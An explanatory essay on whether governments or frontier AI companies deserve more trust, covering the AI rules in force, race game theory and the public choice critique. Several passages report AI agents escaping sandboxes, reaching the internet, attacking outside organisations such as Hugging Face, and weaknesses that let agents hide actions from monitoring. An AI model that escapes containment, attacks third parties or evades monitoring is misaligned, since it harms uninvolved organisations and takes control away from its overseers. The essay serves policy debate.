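# Can Government Be Trusted to Regulate Frontier AI Developers?

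## The question, its terms and the rules now in force

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many people want governments to regulate these companies because they think competition pushes them to cut safety work and take advantage of workers and users. Others reply that people in government have their own interests too, and that nothing guarantees they will behave better. People have had the same argument for decades about banks, medicines and power stations. It has become pressing for AI because some governments now have legal powers over the developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, has been able to fine them.

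The dispute fits into four steps.

1. Competition rewards AI developers for racing one another and for exploiting people.
2. So the state should restrain them.
3. But politicians, officials and voters are self-interested too.
4. So the state deserves no more trust than the firms do.

People who favour regulation accept the first two steps, and most of them can accept step 3. They dispute the inference in step 4, because elections, courts and a free press may still make selfish people behave well. Economists of the public choice school, who study how self-interest shapes politics, defend steps 3 and 4 but dispute the inference in step 2. They argue that a fault in a market is a reason to look for a remedy, and that the state is a remedy only if it would do better than the market.

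Some writers would leave the matter to the market altogether. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of Adam Thierer, a libertarian who argues for "permissionless innovation", in which government enforces existing law and helps industry set voluntary standards. He too rejects step 2. Winter and Bullock think this position usually rests on an unspoken doubt that AI will become very powerful, since hardly anyone would leave a technology with the military importance of nuclear fission to the market. They themselves want governments to hold back on substantive rules for now and spend heavily on learning how to regulate, because they think an unprepared government might regulate incompetently and harm industry without helping the public. The four steps leave out this risk, which exists even if no official is selfish.

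Even if step 4 is sound, it shows only that the state and the firms deserve equal trust, which is not a reason to leave the firms unregulated.

### The terms

Legislators usually define a frontier AI developer by the amount of computing used to train its models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Utah bill that failed in 2026, HB 286, used the same threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The term "frontier developer" includes the company that makes ChatGPT but not a dentist who puts a chatbot on the practice's website.

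*Race dynamics* are competition in which each developer cuts safety work because it expects its rivals to do so, even though they would all prefer that everyone took care. Shopkeepers on the same street can face this problem on public holidays, when each would gladly close if the others did but opens because the others might open. *Exploitation* means a firm's gains from using its stronger position against workers, users or bystanders who can neither refuse nor get compensation. For example, a landlord exploits a tenant who is too ill to move by doubling her rent.

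*Safety* here means preventing serious harm from a model, whether through misuse, malfunction or the model acting outside its developer's control. *Equity* means a fair distribution of AI's benefits, burdens and risks among people. A regulator can achieve safety without equity, just as a new bypass can be safe but shorten commuters' journeys while leaving one row of houses with all the noise.

A *market failure* occurs when self-interested trade leaves people worse off than they could be, for example because third parties bear the harm. A bar's customers may enjoy loud music that keeps the neighbours awake. A *government failure* occurs when state action, given the incentives of those who take it, makes things worse or wastes a chance to improve them. For example, a city may cap taxi licences to please the drivers who already hold one, leaving passengers with longer waits. *Public choice*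 is the branch of economics that explains politics by assuming that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own ends, as buyers and sellers do. A public choice economist would expect a mayor to favour visible projects, such as resurfacing roads, shortly before an election to win votes.

The most important distinction is between a motive and an incentive. A *motive* is what a person wants, and an *incentive* is what the person's situation rewards or punishes. A driver who is late for work wants to drive fast on every road, but slows down on the one with a speed camera. Step 3 is a claim about motives. Step 4 follows only if we also assume that selfish people in office face incentives no better than those of selfish people in business, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

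### What "regulation" covers

People who favour regulating AI can have quite different powers in mind, and how far the state must be trusted depends on which power it is given.

Disclosure duties, which require a developer to publish or report something, demand the least trust in government. The Utah bill, for example, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The official who receives the reports has little to decide. If that official is inactive or biased, journalists, researchers and rival firms can still read whatever the developer made public, though not what it filed in confidence.

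Testing and audit duties also require someone to choose the tests, run them and judge whether the result is good enough. Outsiders can seldom repeat the work because they lack full access to the model, so the public must trust the tester's skill as well as the tester's honesty. *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate those models themselves. They must use standardised and up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and document what they did. Government evaluation comes only later, as a check.

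The power to stop a model, by blocking its release or having it withdrawn, requires the most trust. An official who holds it can wipe out an investment of billions, spare a favoured company or punish one that has fallen out with the government. The same official can also do nothing while a dangerous model goes on sale, and that failure is much harder to see from outside. Proposals differ in where they put the burden of proof. Some of Winter and Bullock's opponents want licensing modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, under which a company could develop only systems already proven safe. In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, made a milder proposal, calling for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

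So a person can coherently trust a government with the reports and not with the off switch.

### The rules in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Duties on frontier developers | Who can enforce them, and how |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act: documentation from all providers of general-purpose models; testing, risk mitigation and incident reports from the most advanced | European Commission, through its AI Office: demand documents, evaluate models, request a withdrawal, fine |
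| US federal | No comprehensive statute; voluntary commitments | Agencies apply general law, such as consumer protection |
| US states | Disclosure: California now, New York from 1 January 2027 | State attorneys general: civil penalties through the courts |
| United Kingdom | No statute for frontier models; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Sector regulators apply general law; no body can compel a test |
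| China | Filing and security assessment for public generative AI services that can sway opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries: warnings, correction orders, suspension of a service |

The EU has gone furthest in setting enforceable rules for AI models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly models capable enough to cause large-scale harm to health, security or rights, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that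 year, its AI Office held what the Commission describes as technical compliance dialogues with the developers.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use a series of escalating measures. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, it then "may request" that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The fine for ignoring the request gives it force. Press accounts such as Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describe this more strongly, as a power to keep a model off the market.

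*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, provides for that fine and caps it at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the cap for any large developer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld or falsified information, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a requested measure. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This review is relevant to worries about step 3, because the officials who impose the fine do not make the final decision on it.

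As of early December 2026, the Commission had used its powers to request information, and no reported case had led to a fine. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks.

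In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for details in October. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), from the French technology site KultureGeek, reported that their replies arrived on 24 November. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

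It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already noted in October. The definition of a general-purpose model that artificialintelligenceact.eu prints beside Article 55 excludes models in research, development or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources rely on this duty when they suggest that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption prevails, the fine will not apply at the stage when these agents escaped.

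Unfinished procedural rules and a small staff also limit the Commission. It has to adopt detailed procedural rules for fines, but Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that these were still a draft in mid-October. Under the draft, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period within which the Commission must act, up to a limit of ten years. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but 40 people is a small team for checking the work of the world's largest AI companies.

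The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and states have been legislating in its absence (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. Both are mainly disclosure laws. At the federal level, the White House has tried to override state AI laws without a statute and has obtained a voluntary accord from six companies. This may change, since the November 2026 elections gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill. Lau and colleagues relay a report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

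The UK and China are at opposite extremes in how much power officials have to stop an AI service. British officials test frontier models with the developers' permission, while Chinese officials can suspend a service. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI also require content to uphold "core socialist values", so the power serves political control as well as safety. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) compares policy documents from 2020 to early 2025 and finds that American policy treats AI mainly as an "innovation gap", EU policy as a "trust deficit" and Chinese policy as a "stability risk". It also finds that all three softened their rules after 2024.

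Events since then fit that finding only in part. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, including those the Act lists by area of use, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). But its power to issue fines over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and a new EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a company at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the percentage a frontier developer can be fined for neglecting systemic risk.

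## The case for state regulation

Even if every executive at a frontier AI developer wants to be careful, a developer that slows down for safety work loses ground to rivals that keep going, and no developer can change that on its own. A government can remove this disadvantage by setting one rule for all developers and punishing those that break it.

A separate argument, about exploitation, would hold even if there were only one developer and no race at all.

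### A race between two firms

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to work carefully or fast. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer, counting its profit and accident risk.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

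If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. Going fast therefore gets A 1 more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the AI companies' position.

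Promises don't help. Even if A is certain that B will keep its word and be careful, A still does better by going fast.

Now suppose the state fines any firm that goes fast. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Once this exceeds 1, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch half of all offenders, the fine must be more than 2. A fine of 3, for example, has an expected penalty of 1.5, so going fast now yields 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, while being careful still yields 3 and 1. Both firms choose to be careful, and neither is fined. Both are also better off than without the rule, so a developer could sincerely ask for regulation.

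The fine has to apply to both firms. If only A faces it, A slows down, B goes fast, and A ends up with 1 instead of 2. This is why advocates of regulation want a body that can bind every developer. The requirement also weakens their case, because a state can bind only the firms in its jurisdiction, and countries may be playing the same game against each other.

The table also assumes that the firms choose only once. If they choose repeatedly, each can threaten to go fast forever after the other's first lapse. A firm that lapses gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so with these numbers it has nothing to gain by lapsing if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. Firms can therefore restrain one another without a state, but only if they can see each other's lapses and expect the race to go on. A firm that hopes to win the race outright next year has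 little to fear from retaliation.

Fines may also be too small to deter developers. If a developer has a 50% chance of being caught, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover has an expected cost of 1.5% of turnover. A developer that expects to gain more than that by skipping a safety test would still skip it. The Commission's power to seek a model's withdrawal from the market is a much bigger threat.

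### More firms, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extends this reasoning to any number of competitors. In its model, each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

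A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). A low µ means the teams are close in capability, so skipping precautions can decide the race.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety level by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*). If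 µ is at least *en*, all teams choose total safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. With µ and *e* both set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% |

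In this model, disaster usually becomes more likely as the number of teams grows or as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions if the runner-up is close behind. But if each team knows only its own capability and µ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in winning the race) is high, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. When µ and enmity between teams are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

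These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. If µ is 2 instead of 1, two teams that know nothing take full precautions and the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues do not measure µ for any real race. The model does show that a race can be deadly even when every team counts a disaster as the worst possible result for itself, because teams can still cut precautions.

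The model gives only partial support to the kinds of regulation that governments have adopted. Setting a minimum *s* for every team would lower the risk directly. Requiring teams to publish how capable their AI systems are could raise it, though the model doesn't cover publishing safety practices. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, but mergers would give the remaining teams more power. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argue for strict rules on frontier models but worry that these would concentrate the market, so they also want governments to subsidise smaller players and use competition law.

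### Exploitation

A company that causes a disaster can lose no more than it owns, while the public may lose far more, so people who had no part in the company's decisions bear some of the harm from its carelessness. A mild example is the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked during tests in 2026, which had not agreed to take part. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that the attack on Hugging Face did minimal economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

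Workers can be in a weak position too. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech to help train a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said that the work had scarred them mentally and that the counselling on offer was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that its fee also had to cover overheads and supervisors.

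Whether this was exploitation depends on whether the workers could really refuse. Workers with few other options can resign, but they cannot bargain for better pay or proper psychological care. Some people would say that a badly paid job is still better than none, but the harm may last long after the wages are spent. The case supports state regulation of employers more clearly than regulation of frontier AI. A well-enforced Kenyan labour law might have helped these workers, but a law on testing models in California or Brussels would not have.

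Firms also know things about their models that buyers and bystanders don't. A customer can tell whether a chatbot writes good emails but not whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Anderljung and Korinek point out that even developers cannot reliably predict what their models can do. Researchers took nine months after GPT-3 became widely available to discover that it reasoned better when asked to think step by step. Anderljung and Korinek want the developers of the riskiest models to prove to a regulator that these are safe enough, because the industry knows far more than the regulator does, though this gap in knowledge also makes it harder for the regulator to judge the proof.

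### What the companies did in 2026

If the race argument is right, we would expect companies to abandon safety promises that put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, it had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in Firm A's position would make the same change, because caution puts it at the greatest disadvantage when its rival is close and moving fast.

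Many of the companies' own employees accept the argument. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which has 1,224 signatories from frontier AI companies. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Some went further. Axios quotes Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

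Amodei called for a slowdown in September. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

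Critics doubt that a chief executive can be neutral about this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that by December the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them the full access they had promised.

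The best evidence against the race argument is that both companies then slowed down without any law forcing them to.

OpenAI paused training after safety failures. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused one type of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted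 environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It also dropped its plan to release the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, after the new model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

Anthropic's delay is harder to reconcile with the race argument, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. The aim was to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies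 are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. In early December the training delay was still in force, and Amodei had said he would extend it if necessary.

The sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will be able to check the new one. The prospectus for the company's share sale had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Anthropic kept releasing products throughout, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. So even this voluntary measure is credible partly because the state punishes companies that lie to investors.

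The pauses disprove the claim that competition prevents a company from slowing down alone. They fit a weaker version, in which companies slow down for weeks rather than years, usually after a scare, and decide for themselves when to start again. The overall pace of development may not have fallen much. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

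A longer slowdown would probably need an agreement, and the companies had not reached one by late November. Exame reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common limit on capability until developers can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But each company uses different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing this score, so a company could stay within the limit while its models kept improving. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four ways to organise a pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Developers could rely on public pressure, agree among themselves, accept the findings of a shared auditor, or obey a law, and only a law would bind a developer that refused to join.

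Amodei now wants legislation, and his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for it. Among other things, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the authorities could block training or release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, so Amodei is apparently willing to accept a wait several times longer if his rivals have to accept it too, as one would expect from the race argument.

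### Reputation, customers and lawsuits

Some people think companies already have enough reasons to behave responsibly. A developer known for recklessness may lose customers and staff, and anyone it harms can sue.

Amodei offers some evidence for this himself. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said focusing on safety will have a cost but is worth it to maintain confidence in American companies. Investors did not seem to mind caution either. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on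 the day it announced its delay. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding them to its global indexes, so we cannot tell how much the announcement contributed to the rise.

Concern for reputation restrains companies only where outsiders can see what they do. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. No customer could have discovered these weaknesses. The evaluators found them because OpenAI gave them access, and a company with worse problems has more reason to refuse it. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had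 not verified this.

Customers also care mostly about what a product does for them. They might leave a developer whose chatbot leaked their messages, but they have less reason to leave one whose model helps a stranger attack a hospital, especially if the model is cheap and good. And AI companies have to recoup enormous investments. Anderljung and Korinek expect this to push them to release models widely even without adequate safeguards.

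Lawsuits help people who are not customers, and they give a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes a reason to take care. But a court usually acts after the damage is done, the victims have to show who caused it, and a bankrupt company cannot compensate them in full. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the rare, enormous accidents that worry safety researchers most. Anderljung and Korinek think holding companies liable for reckless releases would probably require new legislation anyway. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, with no protection from lawsuits for companies that comply with AI law, and thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

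## The public choice case against trusting the state

Public choice economists extend Amodei's distrust of self-regulation to the state officials who would regulate the companies instead. They argue that these officials are much the same sort of people as chief executives, and that politics often rewards them for serving small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense.

### The same people in a different job

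James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1986, helped found the public choice school. In *Politics Without Romance*, Buchanan (2003) complains that economists of the mid-20th century compared real markets with an ideal, then assumed that governments would perfectly correct the faults they found. He had made the same complaint in a 1979 essay with that title. In a passage that Cafe Hayek (2016) quotes, he calls it "simple and obvious wisdom" to compare institutions as we can expect them to work in practice.

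Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan made the complaint a rule of method in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), one chapter of which is on Econlib as *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*. They argued that an economist who assumes people pursue their own interests in markets must assume the same about people in politics. Otherwise, the state looks better only because the economist assumed its officials were less selfish. Anyone who believes that officials behave better than managers must identify what in the rules of politics causes this.

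The rule supports step 3 of the dispute, that people in government are self-interested too. It doesn't establish step 4, that the state deserves no more trust than the firms, because Brennan and Buchanan accept that political rules may restrain people in ways that market rules don't.

Brennan and Buchanan don't believe that everyone is selfish. They give the example of a customer who pays a builder in advance. The customer may think the builder is honest but still has the contract drafted as if he were a rogue, in case he turns out to be one. By the same reasoning, a law that lets an official withdraw an AI model from the market should be written with a dishonest official in mind.

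They also have a mathematical argument for pessimism. The harm people do with power tends to grow faster than the degree to which they abuse it. In their example of a monopoly, the loss to society rises with the square of the amount by which the firm restricts output. Suppose half of all officials never abuse a power, the other half abuse it to degree 10, and the harm is the square of the abuse. The average degree of abuse is 5, so anyone who plans for the average official will expect a harm of 25. But half the officials do no harm and the other half do 100 each, so the actual average is 50.

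The same reasoning applies to AI developers, though. If one reckless company can do more harm than several careful ones can make up for, lawmakers should write the rules with the worst company in mind. Brennan and Buchanan also admit that tight limits on officials will sometimes stop a good official from doing something useful. The harm could be enormous if those limits keep an official from stopping a dangerous model.

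Buchanan concedes that people in politics may partly pursue what they consider the general interest. His remedy, a constitution that limits what governments can do for favoured groups, may depend on their doing so, because *Politics Without Romance* gives no selfish reason to defend those limits against a group that offers to pay for an exception. *Romance or No Romance?* (2016) makes this objection, arguing that Buchanan's model needs an ethical attitude to protect the rules.

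### Why voters don't study AI policy

Elections are supposed to make selfish politicians serve the public. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, assumes that parties make policy only to win votes, much as miners dig coal only for their wages. That could serve the public well if voters knew which policies were good for them. But learning takes time, and one voter's knowledge hardly ever changes the result, so voters have little reason to learn, which is known as rational ignorance. In his book of the same year, quoted by the blogger DBx (2017), Downs writes that a single vote is "lost in a sea of other votes".

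*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used polls and forecasts for each state to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. The estimate was about 1 in 60 million for the average voter and 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote mattered most.

Suppose a voter would gain $10,000 over her lifetime if the candidate with the better AI policy won. She would need ten hours to find out which candidate that is, and she values her time at $20 an hour.

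- The expected gain from her vote is $10,000 ÷ 60 million, or about a sixtieth of a cent. In the states where votes matter most, it is a tenth of a cent.
- The cost of learning is 10 × $20 = $200.
- For the learning to pay off, she would have to gain more than $200 × 60 million = $12 billion from the right result.

The calculation changes if she cares about other people. Suppose the better policy is worth only $100 to each of 300 million Americans, or $30 billion. Dividing that by 60 million makes the right vote worth $500 to a voter who cares about everyone as much as herself, so she should study. If she cares about strangers only a tenth as much, it is worth about $50, which would justify an hour's trip to the polling station but not ten hours of reading. Somin (2006) also concludes, in *Knowledge about Ignorance*, that it is often rational to vote but not to become well informed.

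The rational ignorance argument depends on voters caring much less about strangers than about themselves, though they needn't be completely selfish. It also depends on voters learning about politics only to choose a candidate, whereas many people follow the news because they enjoy it or think they should.

Voter ignorance also gives power to people who can influence voters. Downs points out that anyone who can afford to inform voters will choose the facts that suit their own cause. A government that wants votes will therefore listen more to people who can sway many votes than to people who control only their own vote.

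### Small groups with large stakes

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups organise and others don't. A lobbying campaign benefits every member of a group, even those who did nothing, so each member would prefer the others to do the work. This is much less of an obstacle when there are only a few members with a lot at stake. Michael Munger borrows an illustration from David Hume in an introduction to public choice for Econlib. Two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail without him, but a thousand can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

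A rule that keeps out competitors might earn five AI developers an extra $200 million each and cost 300 million customers $10 each in higher prices. The developers would gain $1 billion and the customers would lose $3 billion, so the rule would be bad for the country. But any of the developers could spend $20 million lobbying for it and still gain $180 million if it passed. Few customers would spend an afternoon fighting it to save $10, so a politician who wants to be re-elected would hear mostly from the developers.

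George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, took this further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, contrary to the usual view that governments imposed it to protect the public. A state can give an industry subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back substitute products and fix prices. In return, the industry can give politicians votes and money. In one test, Stigler looked at the weight limits American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and lower where trucks competed most directly with the railways.

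Competing for government favours is wasteful in itself. Economists call it *rent-seeking*, an idea Buchanan traces to a 1967 paper by Gordon Tullock. If three companies each spend $40 million lobbying for a privilege worth $100 million, they spend $120 million in total, and none of it produces anything customers want.

### Developers who ask for regulation

If Stigler is right, we should be suspicious when an industry asks for rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke the licences. Microsoft and Google also called for regulation.

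Bruce Yandle discusses these appeals in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He is known for the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that wanted American states to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted the ban for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted it because it closed the legal shops for a day. Yandle thinks regulation lasts longest when it has both kinds of supporter, because the moral campaigners make it respectable and the profiteers have a reason to keep paying for it. He thinks Altman could be both at once. Altman may truly fear for humanity, but a licensing system would also let OpenAI help write the standards that later companies would have to meet.

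The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the campaigners are sincere, but worries that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. A $5 million safety report would use 0.05% of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million.

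But we can't infer much about a company's motives from its request for regulation, since an honest firm that was tired of racing would ask for it too. The details of the request are better evidence. A bootlegger would want rules that hurt smaller rivals most, while a company that only wanted to escape the race would accept rules that exempted small developers, as long as they bound its close competitors. The Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act both have thresholds that spare small firms, which a company wouldn't ask for if its main aim were to keep newcomers out. Even so, a threshold that exempts a start-up today may catch it once it has grown enough to become a threat.

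### Three arguments about AI

Public choice theorists developed these ideas with industries such as trucking and farming in mind. Three recent authors argue that AI makes the problem of regulation worse, but they disagree about what to do.

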